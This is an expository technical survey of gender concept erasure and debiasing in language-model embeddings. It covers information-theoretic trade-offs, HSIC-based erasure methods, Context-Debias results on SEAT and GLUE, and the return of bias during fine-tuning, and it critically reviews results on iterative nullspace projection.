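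The following method reaches 60% accuracy if both gender and occupation can be read from the original embedding. It marks every male nurse as "nurse" and every female engineer as "engineer". It also correctly marks one in nine female nurses and one in nine male engineers, and marks everyone else "unclear". Within each gender, 10% are marked "nurse", 10% "engineer" and 80% "unclear", so the mark contains no information about gender. The occupation is certain for 20% of people, and the rest are equally likely to be nurses or engineers. The mark therefore keeps 0.2 bits of information about occupation, the most that any method can keep in this example.

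The inequality also implies that an embedding that fully reveals the occupation must carry at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about gender, because the occupation itself does. Perfect erasure must therefore remove some information about the occupation. Linear erasure can avoid this loss only because it allows gender information to remain.

The same reasoning applies to Context-Debias. Let A be whether a profession is stereotypically feminine or masculine. A profession's name determines A, so an embedding that still identifies the word "nurse" also fully determines A. Unless an orthogonality loss also removes the information that identifies the word, it can at most hide the stereotype from simpler classifiers.

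### Trade-offs measured on biographies

Two nonlinear methods from 2026 are designed to make embeddings fully independent of the concept. Researchers tested both on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labeled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender, to see how much other information is lost. Men make up 53.7% of the people, so a probe with no information about gender can reach that accuracy by always predicting male. Always predicting professor, the most common profession, gives about 30% accuracy.

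Both methods transform the embeddings of a frozen language model. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares two variables through a large family of nonlinear functions. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove gender in many small rounds. In each round, a small network lowers the HSIC between the embeddings and gender while keeping the HSIC between the new and old embeddings high. A second step then looks for functions of the result that align with the original information but are uncorrelated with gender, and passes them to the next round. A supervised version also uses the profession labels.

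Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder whose decoder receives the gender label as a separate input. The loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the HSIC between Z and gender. Since the decoder is told the gender, Z does not need to carry it. For a deterministic encoder that achieves independence,

I(Z;X) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A)

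so perfect reconstruction from Z and A makes the last term zero and reaches the limit for the embedding as a whole.

The table uses results from Simai and colleagues to compare the methods at similar levels of remaining gender information. Most values after erasure are approximate. The ranges cover Obliviator with and without profession labels. The autoencoder never uses these labels.

| Model | Profession accuracy before | Gender accuracy after | Profession accuracy after: autoencoder | Profession accuracy after: Obliviator |
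|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5% | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | – | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 84.8% | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83.4% | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The Llama row looks best partly because more gender information remains. The results may also somewhat overstate how well every method performs, since Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off.

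Erasure was nearly complete. Other types of classifier predicted gender from the BERT embeddings with accuracy at most 3.1 points above the majority rate. On two tweet datasets, where the concept was race as inferred from dialect, Simai and colleagues tested directly for independence. They never detected dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets but did in 23 of 40 samples of 5,000.

### Whether the model causes the cost

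Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more profession accuracy with DeepSeek and Llama than with BERT and GPT-2. When given profession labels, Obliviator could erase gender from DeepSeek's embeddings with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off reflects the dependencies a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link".

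The task limit, H(Y|A), supports part of this. It is the same for all four models because the biographies are the same, so it cannot explain why the models differ. It is also fairly loose for this dataset. A two-valued concept has at most 1 bit of entropy, so H(Y|A) is at most 1 bit below the full entropy of the 28 professions, whereas the occupation in the nurses and engineers example had only 1 bit in total.

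But the erasure method matters at least as much as the model. On the same BERT embeddings and at about the same level of gender information, profession accuracy was 56% with unsupervised Obliviator and 74% with the autoencoder. So 18 of the 24.5 points that Obliviator lost could have been kept without changing the model or the data. A trade-off curve from one method gives only an upper limit on how much accuracy erasure must lose for a given model.

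The results with the autoencoder, the better method, also weaken the evidence that more capable models lose less accuracy from erasure. DeepSeek lost about 8.5 points of accuracy and BERT about 6.5. DeepSeek was still more accurate after erasure, but it had started with higher accuracy.

In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied how strongly sentiment was associated with race in the data. They used tweets labelled happy or sad, encoded by the DeepMoji model. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy before erasure and once a probe's accuracy on race had fallen to 55%. The last column gives H(Y|A), assuming equal numbers of happy and sad tweets.

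| Happy tweets in African-American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Task limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 0.97 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 0.88 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 0.72 |

The loss grew from less than 1 point to nearly 15 although the model stayed the same, so the loss cannot depend on the model alone. The task limit of 0.72 bits does not explain it either, because a classifier that is right 72% of the time conveys only about 0.15 bits about a balanced two-way label. Akbari and colleagues suggest that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the dependence between the embeddings and race. A method fitted to such a sample can treat features of happy tweets as features of African-American English and remove them too.

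Simai and colleagues separated these factors in a simulation. They generated artificial embeddings from three independent numbers and a four-valued concept that depended on the first number to an adjustable degree. After erasure, a probe predicted the concept no better than chance at every degree of dependence. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable throughout. Only the first became harder to recover, and most of its information survived up to a dependence of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

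## Bias and task performance measured after debiasing

Theory sets a minimum for the damage done by removing a concept, but a training run can do far more damage and still leave much of the concept in place. Kaneko and Bollegala measured the remaining bias and the damage for Context-Debias in 2021, and other researchers extended the measurements over the next two years. These results are now historical, and nearly all of them come from encoder models, which turn text into embeddings rather than generate it. The largest of these models had about 355 million parameters.

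### SEAT, GLUE and the inference test

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts words into plain sentences such as "This is a doctor" and compares the embeddings of the sentences. Suppose one wants to know whether a model associates mathematics with men and the arts with women. For each sentence x about mathematics or the arts, one calculates

s(x) = average cosine with masculine sentences − average cosine with feminine sentences

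The effect size is the average of s over the mathematics sentences minus its average over the arts sentences, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the sentences. For example, if two mathematics sentences score 0.3 and 0.1 and two arts sentences score −0.1 and −0.3, the averages differ by 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.22, and the effect size is 1.8. Zero means no association, and a negative value means an association opposite to the stereotype.

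SEAT is an awkward test for an orthogonality loss because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. It therefore measures how consistently two groups of sentences differ in gender rather than how much gender information their embeddings contain. If training shrank all four scores to a tenth of their size, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and the effect size would still be 1.8.

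Kaneko and Bollegala used three versions of the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT-6 tests whether male names are closer to words about careers and female names to words about family. SEAT-7 contrasts mathematics with the arts, and SEAT-8 contrasts science with the arts.

To check that the debiased models still worked, Kaneko and Bollegala tested them on five of the nine GLUE tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned the model on labelled examples and then scored it on others. They chose tasks with relatively little training data so that this fine-tuning would disturb the debiased models as little as possible. The tasks were judging the sentiment of a review (SST-2), recognising paraphrases (MRPC), rating how similar two sentences are (STS-B), deciding whether one sentence implies another (RTE) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI).

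Their third test was Dev and colleagues' inference test, in which the unbiased answer is always "neutral". Before running it, they trained the model on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled as implied, neutral or contradictory.

### Scores for five models

The table shows the results for the setting that Kaneko and Bollegala recommend, which penalises the target word at every layer. The SEAT columns give the average absolute effect size across the three tests. "Random" is the control with randomly drawn target and attribute words.

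| Model | SEAT: original | Debiased | Random | GLUE: original | Debiased | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

SEAT bias fell sharply only in RoBERTa and ALBERT, the two models that also lost more than 11 points on GLUE.

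Debiasing lowered BERT's score on SEAT-6 from 1.04 to 0.68. SEAT-6 is the least independent of the three tests because Kaneko and Bollegala had tuned the method on its development data. On SEAT-7, the score went from 0.18 to −0.09. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, measured the same unmodified version of BERT and got −0.12 on SEAT-7. The two groups' scores for the original model therefore differ by 0.30, slightly more than the 0.27 change after debiasing.

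DistilBERT's average barely changed because training reversed two of its associations. SEAT-7 went from 0.31 to −0.83 and SEAT-8 from 0.74 to −0.66, so the model came to associate mathematics and science with women about as strongly as it had associated science with men. Kaneko and Bollegala summarise each model by its number of statistically significant effects, which fell from two to one for DistilBERT. But they mark no negative effect as significant, even one of −1.34, so they apparently tested only for bias in the stereotypical direction.

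These scores are for the last layer. When Kaneko and Bollegala averaged over all layers, the debiased RoBERTa scored 0.61 on SEAT-8, compared with 0.02 at the last layer. Much of the association therefore remained in the earlier layers, even though the loss was applied to every layer. In ALBERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, training on all layers gave lower averages than training on only the first or last layer. In BERT, penalising only the last layer did just as well.

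The small changes in GLUE score after debiasing mean little because one of the tasks, WNLI, has only 71 test sentences. BERT got two more of them wrong after debiasing, which accounts for more than half of its drop from 75.8 to 74.9. DistilBERT and ELECTRA appear to improve only because of WNLI. Without it, all three models lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points.

RoBERTa and ALBERT had much larger losses, of nearly 15 points each when WNLI is excluded. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, RoBERTa fell from 71.8% to 53.8% and ALBERT from 70.0% to 54.9%, not much better than the score of about 50% expected from guessing.

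### Whether removing gender caused the damage

The random-word control lowered GLUE performance about as much as the real method did. RoBERTa averaged 66.5 and ALBERT 66.7, both slightly below their scores after real debiasing. But the control removed almost none of ALBERT's SEAT bias and less than half of RoBERTa's.

The other settings also suggest that losing gender information did not cause the damage. Kaneko and Bollegala trained six versions of each model, and every version of RoBERTa and ALBERT lost at least 11 points on the GLUE average. One version of RoBERTa, with the penalty on every word at all layers, was barely debiased. It scored 1.27, 0.86 and 1.14 on the three SEAT tests, compared with 1.21, 1.34 and 1.01 originally. If losing gender information had caused the damage, this version should have kept more of its ability, but its GLUE average was 68.9, almost the same as that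 of the version with far less bias.

Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that RoBERTa and ALBERT are more sensitive to fine-tuning and lost information from their original training. The control result fits this explanation, but the loss itself may also have caused the damage. It penalises similarity to each attribute word's whole average embedding, most of which may have nothing to do with gender. The control uses the same kind of penalty, so it can't show whether the damage came from fine-tuning as such or from penalising what all these words share.

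Tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces, may also affect the GLUE losses. BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA all use the WordPiece algorithm, while RoBERTa and ALBERT each use a different one. *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala, 2023) compared 39 encoder models and found that size, training objective and tokenization were the factors most closely associated with both bias and task performance. It did not study how models respond to debiasing, so the match between tokenization and the GLUE losses may be a coincidence. The match could also result from a fault in how the training code locates the target word when the text is split differently.

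The control's words came from the lists of gendered words and stereotyped professions, so many of its random pairs still matched a profession with a gendered word. It therefore removed some gender information by accident, which may be why RoBERTa's SEAT-7 score fell from 1.34 to 0.40. Words unrelated to gender, such as the names of tools and colours, would make a cleaner control. A second run could keep the original lists but penalise the difference of means, which would show how much of the damage came from the shared part of the attribute vectors.

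The inference test raises a similar doubt about the benefit. Kaneko and Bollegala ran it on BERT and reported the average probability of "neutral" (net neutral), the share of pairs where "neutral" was the most probable answer, and the share where its probability was at least 0.7. The table also gives accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs.

| BERT | Net neutral | "Neutral" most probable | Probability at least 0.7 | MNLI accuracy |
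|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3 | 96.4 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| Projection of the input vectors | 85.5 | 97.3 | 88.3 | 80.8 |
| Context-Debias | 87.8 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 80.7 |
| Random words | 85.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 80.5 |

Context-Debias raised the net neutral score by 5.5 points, and a control using random words raised it by 3.5, so more than half of the gain did not depend on pairing professions with gendered words. The control even matched the projection method of Dev and colleagues on this measure. The remaining 2 points may be a real effect of the method, but Kaneko and Bollegala do not report how much the score varies between training runs.

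Scores on this test also depend heavily on the setup. The original BERT's net neutral score here is about twice what Dev and colleagues measured, so only comparisons within one study are meaningful.

### Losses on sentences with gendered words

An average score over a whole benchmark may hide worse performance on the sentences that debiasing affects most. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, therefore measured performance separately on GLUE sentences with female words, those with male words and those with names of occupations. They used one version of BERT and applied Context-Debias during the fine-tuning for each task. The table shows the change in score for six of the nine tasks.

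| Task | All sentences | Female words | Male words | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.32 | −0.86 | −0.71 | −0.55 |
| MNLI (inference) | −0.05 | −0.47 | −0.43 | −0.32 |
| RTE (inference) | −0.43 | −0.65 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | +0.25 | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | +0.14 | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | +0.22 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

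On MNLI, the drop in performance was about nine times as large for sentences with female words as for all sentences. On QNLI, QQP and SST-2, performance rose slightly overall but fell slightly on sentences with female words. Kaneko and colleagues also tested gender-swapped training text and a higher rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For all three methods and all nine tasks, results were worse on sentences with female words than overall.

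A further experiment varied the strength of debiasing by swapping gendered words in anywhere from none to all of the training sentences. The loss on sentences with gendered words or occupations grew as the share of training sentences with swapped words increased, but the loss on the full QQP and MNLI test sets rose and fell without a clear trend. The first result makes it more likely that debiasing caused the losses, although swapping can do harm in its own way, for instance by turning "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant".

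The exact figures are less trustworthy than the overall pattern. The study reports that 8,875 of the 9,832 MNLI test examples (90%) contain a male word. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) had earlier counted 139,575 masculine words in about 392,700 MNLI training examples in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, so at most 36% of those examples could contain one. The later count may have included strings of letters inside other words, such as the "he" in "the".

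The scores do not fit the counts well either. For QNLI, all but 92 of 5,463 examples supposedly contain a male word. If those examples lost 0.06 points and the whole set gained 0.25, the other 92 must have gained about 18 points, which is hard to believe. The study supports checking gendered sentences separately, but it does not support a precise estimate of how much their results differ from the average.

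### Bias in the model and bias in its uses

SEAT is an intrinsic test, which measures bias in a model without having it perform a task. An extrinsic test measures bias in a task the model performs after fine-tuning, such as recognising people's occupations. Developers often rely on intrinsic tests because they need no task data, but an intrinsic test can replace an extrinsic one only if its results predict bias in the task.

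Kaneko and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds. They debiased each of seven models (four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of ALBERT) in three separate ways, using Context-Debias, gender-swapped text and increased dropout, which gave 28 models including the originals.

The three intrinsic measures use pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not. Each measure is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives a higher likelihood to the stereotyped sentence, minus 50, so zero means no overall preference. The measures differ in how they calculate likelihood. The StereoSet score uses the probability of the words that differ between the two sentences, given the words they share. The CrowS-Pairs score uses the probability of the shared words, given the words that differ. AULA uses the probability of every word, weighted by the attention that word receives in the model.

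The three extrinsic tests were:

- BiasBios, which uses the biographies of Bias in Bios. The score is the gap between men and women in how often the model recognises their occupation correctly, averaged over 28 occupations.
- STS-bias, which compares how similar the model rates "A nurse is walking" to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". The score is the correlation, across professions, between this difference and the actual share of each gender in the profession.
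- NLI-bias, which uses the inference test and takes the difference between sentences about women and sentences about men in how often the model answers "neutral".

All three debiasing methods reduced bias on the intrinsic measures. They also reduced it on STS-bias but often increased it on BiasBios and NLI-bias. For the basic version of BERT, Context-Debias reduced bias on every intrinsic measure and increased it on every extrinsic one.

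Kaneko and colleagues trace this to the task data, which can carry bias in two ways. The texts themselves can contain stereotypes, or the labels can, as when someone has marked "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking". All three training sets also mention men more often than women:

| Training data | Examples | Feminine words | Masculine words |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 5,700 | 1,304 | 2,126 |
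| BiasBios | 251,000 | 20,720 | 35,412 |
| MNLI | 392,700 | 55,588 | 139,575 |

The number of models that became more biased on the task was higher for datasets with a larger imbalance. But those datasets were also larger, and a larger dataset means more training steps in which the debiased model can change. Three datasets are too few to tell whether the imbalance or the additional training explains the result.

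The researchers then ranked the 28 models by each test and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Before fine-tuning, only two of the nine pairings of an intrinsic and an extrinsic test gave a statistically significant τ. The highest was 0.53, between the StereoSet score and STS-bias, so the two tests put about three in four pairs of models in the same order. Between the CrowS-Pairs score and BiasBios, τ was −0.17, so the model with the better CrowS-Pairs score did worse on BiasBios slightly more often than not.

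After fine-tuning, only one correlation was significant, again between the StereoSet score and STS-bias, and it had dropped to 0.38. The significance tests probably understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 28 models as independent although they derive from only seven originals. Even so, the correlations are too weak to justify approving a model for a task on intrinsic scores alone, as Kaneko and colleagues also conclude.

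### Relearning during later training

Kaneko and colleagues measured extrinsic bias in two of the models every 500 steps of fine-tuning, up to step 5,500, to see how bias returns. The scores rose on all three tasks in both the debiased and original models, and the debiased models' advantage gradually shrank. Some debiased models were more biased than the originals even at the first measurements.

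The rising bias curves alone do not prove relearning, because a classifier's bias score can also rise as it gets better at the task. Early in training, it answers almost at random and so treats men and women much alike, whatever the embeddings contain. The shrinking gap between the original and debiased models is better evidence, since both were trained for the same number of steps. It shows that most of the benefit of debiasing did not last. It does not show whether gender information returned to the embeddings or only the classifier's use of them changed.

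Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with a debiasing penalty, discarded the classifier, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on another dataset without the penalty. For comparison, they repeated both stages with no penalty in either, and trained other models on the second dataset alone.

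In their clearest result, they split a collection of posts labelled for hate speech in half, with one half for each training stage. They tested whether the final model wrongly flagged harmless sentences more often when these mentioned particular groups, such as Muslims. The disparity was 21.5 after training on the second half alone, 17.7 with an ordinary first stage and 10.0 with a debiased one. Applying the penalty directly in the final training lowered it further, to 4.8.

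The benefit was smaller when the second dataset differed from the first. The table gives the same disparity for two hate speech datasets, each used as the first stage for the other. In the last row, which concerns gender, the first stage was occupation prediction and the second was working out whom a pronoun refers to. The score in that row is the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Lower scores are better in every row, and ± shows the spread between runs.

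| Second dataset | Second stage only | Ordinary first stage | Debiased first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts (hate speech) | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 12.2 ± 3.3 |
| Stormfront posts (hate speech) | 11.5 ± 5.1 | 8.3 ± 2.5 | 6.9 ± 1.1 |
| OntoNotes (pronouns) | 8.0 ± 0.5 | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 9.3 ± 1.4 |

In the hate speech rows, most of the improvement came from adding a first stage. Debiasing that stage gave a further gain, but one no larger than the variation between runs. For gender, two stages gave worse results than one, and debiasing made up only part of the difference.

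Kaneko and colleagues reply that Jin and colleagues tested one model and only two datasets related to gender, whereas their own study covered seven models, three debiasing methods and six measures. This is a fair objection to the claim about gender, although Jin and colleagues also used four datasets for other biases. The studies also differ in when they debiased the model. Jin and colleagues applied their penalty while the model was learning a task, and they suggest that later training is unlikely to undo the debiasing if the model has found a solution that both performs the task and reduces bias. Context-Debias does not train the model on a task, so it does not prepare the model for later task training.

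The penalties also differed from an orthogonality loss. One penalized the model for relying on particular words, and the other trained it to keep a classifier from predicting the concept. The 2022 results are more relevant to whether gender stays removed after training with an orthogonality loss, and they are mostly negative.

Jin and colleagues froze the debiased encoder in tests on three pairs of datasets. Bias fell in one pair and rose in the other two. They suggest that a frozen encoder is less able to adapt, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading cues.

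### What GLUE fails to detect

Meade and colleagues compared five debiasing methods on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They did not include Context-Debias, but two of the five methods are projections. One of these, SentenceDebias, removes a gender subspace from sentence embeddings. In GPT-2, it lowered the GLUE average only from 73.0 to 72.6 but raised perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5. The model had become much worse at predicting text, which the GLUE average did not reflect because fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks had largely made up for the damage.

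In BERT, repeated projection reduced the average SEAT effect from 0.62 to 0.20 and lowered the GLUE score by one point, while a masked-word version of perplexity rose from 4.5 to 6.2. A GLUE score close to the original, like that of BERT after Context-Debias, therefore shows that the model can still learn these tasks, but is weak evidence that the embeddings have kept their other information.

Debiasing can also improve a model's bias score by damaging the model. A model that chooses at random between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped sentence gets the ideal stereotype score of 50% on StereoSet. Meade and colleagues stress that such tests can reveal bias but can't establish its absence. The original GPT-2 showed no significant gender bias on SEAT, but it preferred the stereotyped option 62.7% of the time on StereoSet.

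Results on different bias tests still conflict in recent work. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for a dozen earlier methods on BERT, again without Context-Debias. One method, FineDeb, lowered the StereoSet score for race from 57.0 to 50.8, close to the ideal of 50, but raised the CrowS-Pairs score for race from 58.1 to 65.2. At least one conflict in the list is probably a misprint. Repeated projection has a StereoSet gender score of 67.25, which would mean that it made BERT more biased, but the earlier survey gives 57.25. The other StereoSet gender scores for the methods in that survey are identical in both papers.

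### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on gender in encoder models changes the training text or the model's predictions instead of penalising a direction. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, continued BERT's pretraining on gender-balanced text. Their bias score, based on the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about professions, fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and they report no loss of performance on downstream tasks. They measured bias in masked-word prediction, the same task they trained the model on, so the result may not carry over to other uses.

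*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) tests models after fine-tuning, using the same three tasks as the 2022 study. Its more careful way of swapping gendered words did about as well as ordinary swapping on two tasks and better on the third, at least in BERT. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) trains the model to move its predictions towards a chosen distribution. DistilBERT's GLUE average was 0.79 before this training and 0.79 or 0.80 after it, depending on the target. These scores are averages over five training runs.

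None of these three studies tests an orthogonality loss, and neither do two others that bear on whether such a loss could work. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trained a BERT model and fitted a new linear classifier for gender at each stage of training. The classifier's accuracy levelled off just above 92% after about 20 passes through the data, and the gender information was spread over many of the embedding's entries. Deleting a single entry therefore wouldn't remove the information, but removing a single direction still might, since one direction can draw on every entry.

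Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied five search models that rank documents by comparing their embeddings with the query's. These models can score a document differently when only its gendered words change. Chen and colleagues traced the difference from the input vectors to a few attention heads, the components that move information between words, mostly in the last two layers. The same heads also help match words in the query with words in the document, so penalizing everything they produce could make search results worse. Penalizing one direction would avoid this only if gender and word matching occupy different directions in the heads' output. Chen and colleagues did not establish whether they do, and leave projection to future work.

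Adding a multiple of a gender direction to the embeddings at the input brought the scores of male and female versions of a document closer together, whether the push was towards male or towards female. It was unclear whether this was a real neutralising effect or noise. As with the random-word control, a smaller gap between the genders does not by itself show that an intervention acted on gender.

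Only Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, retested Kaneko and Bollegala's method. They call it "Orthogonal Projection" and describe it as a linear projection added after training, although the method in the paper they cite fine-tunes the model. Their DiFair scores for gender-neutral sentences match those of Context-Debias in the original DiFair study, so they probably used the fine-tuned models from that study.

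| Model | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet combined (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BERT, Context-Debias | 53.4 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa, original | 55.0 | 66.5 |
| RoBERTa, Context-Debias | 51.5 | 69.2 |

Both models improved on both benchmarks, although BERT's DiFair score had fallen. The StereoSet score combines fairness with the ability to rank sensible sentences above nonsense, so RoBERTa was probably not severely damaged here. If so, the 2021 collapse on GLUE was not inevitable with this method.

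Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then measured how easily a probe could learn a person's gender from the embeddings of biographies. They fed the data to the probe in blocks and counted how many bits it needed to encode the gender labels in each new block, given what it had learned from the earlier ones. A probe that learns nothing needs one bit per label. The score is the factor by which the probe reduces this cost, so a higher score means that gender is easier to read. (The paper prints the ratio upside down, but its numbers fit this definition.)

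In the original models, the score was highest at the last layer, about 23 in both sizes of BERT. Most debiasing methods, including Context-Debias, failed to remove the gender information, even where results on the bias benchmarks had improved. Training on gender-swapped text from the start worked best, lowering the large BERT's last-layer score from 23.1 to 12.0. At a score of 12, the probe still needed only about 0.08 bits per label, which corresponds to giving the correct gender a typical probability of 94%.

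Requiring that a probe fail to recover gender from biographies is a demanding standard for Context-Debias. Biographies usually contain pronouns that state the person's gender, and the preservation term is meant to keep that information. To show whether the stereotype had been removed, the probe would have to be run on sentences about a nurse or an engineer that contain no other clue to gender.

Fine-tuning on occupation prediction, without any debiasing, reduced the gender information far more than most of the debiasing methods had. In many cases the score fell below that of a network given the same fine-tuning from random weights. This result and Kaneko and colleagues' finding that models relearn bias during fine-tuning can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Kaneko and colleagues measured whether the model treated men and women differently in its answers, while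 Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured how easily a probe could read gender from the embeddings. A classifier needs only a little gender information to treat the two groups differently. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the bias after fine-tuning lies in the new classifier, which a penalty on the embeddings during earlier training can't affect.

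## How a removed concept returns during training

Bias can return when a debiased model is trained on a new task, but a concept can also persist while the penalty against it is still being applied. The penalty may not have covered all the directions that carried the concept, or training may have re-encoded the concept, either along another direction or in a nonlinear form. The early evidence comes from static embeddings, where much of the concept had never been removed.

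### Gender in the neighbourhoods of words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two sets of debiased word vectors. The first was the Google News set, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased by projection. The second was GN-GloVe, whose training concentrates gender in the last entry of each vector and pushes the other entries of neutral words towards orthogonality with the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". They labelled the remaining words as male-biased or female-biased by their component along "he" minus "she" in vectors that had not been debiased, then checked whether these labels could be recovered from the debiased vectors.

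| Test | Google News, original | Google News, projected | GloVe, ordinary | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Nonlinear classifier, unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

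For the first row, an algorithm sorted the 500 most biased words of each gender into two clusters without access to the labels. For the second, a support vector machine that can fit curved boundaries learned from 1,000 words and predicted the labels of 4,000 others. The correlations compare a word's original bias with the share of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours.

A projection removes one of 300 components, so most distances between words hardly change. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

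Their tests partly detect ordinary meaning. The most female-biased words in the Google News set include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased include "burly" and "training camp". A method that made such words indistinguishable would have to destroy much of their meaning. But a classifier trained on past hiring decisions could still learn to favour men from these words. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, found a similar problem in current text embeddings of 1,112 applications to a master's programme. A linear model predicted the applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.996, and deleting explicit gender markers from the text often left some of the signal.

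### Removing one classifier direction after another

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) responded with iterative nullspace projection, which *Amnesic Probing* applied to BERT. Each round trains a new linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors orthogonal to its weights. The rounds continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

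The procedure was tested on GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated the male-biased words from the female-biased ones perfectly before the procedure, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds. The gender clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared, and the overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%.

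Learned directions removed gender much better than hand-picked ones. After ten rounds of removing learned directions, a linear classifier predicted gender correctly 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "she" and "he". Ravfogel and colleagues infer that embeddings carry gender in many subtle ways that people would not think to list.

Nonlinear information remained, since a neural network with one hidden layer could still identify a word's gender label with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine of the kind Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear probe is weak evidence that the information is gone. The neighbours of professions also kept most of their bias, with the correlation falling only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" stays close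 to other scientific words, which were originally male-biased.

So many rounds are needed partly because projecting out classifier weights can leave much of the difference of means in place. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the 35 rounds with a single projection along the difference of means. This protected against linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, although the 35 rounds did better on the Word Embedding Association Test.

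Many rounds can also reduce accuracy on the main task. For BERT embeddings of biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove 300 of the 768 dimensions, one per classifier. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095. *Shielded Representations* (2023) later replaced the linear classifiers with neural networks and projected each embedding along the network's gradient at that point, so that the procedure also affects nonlinear information.

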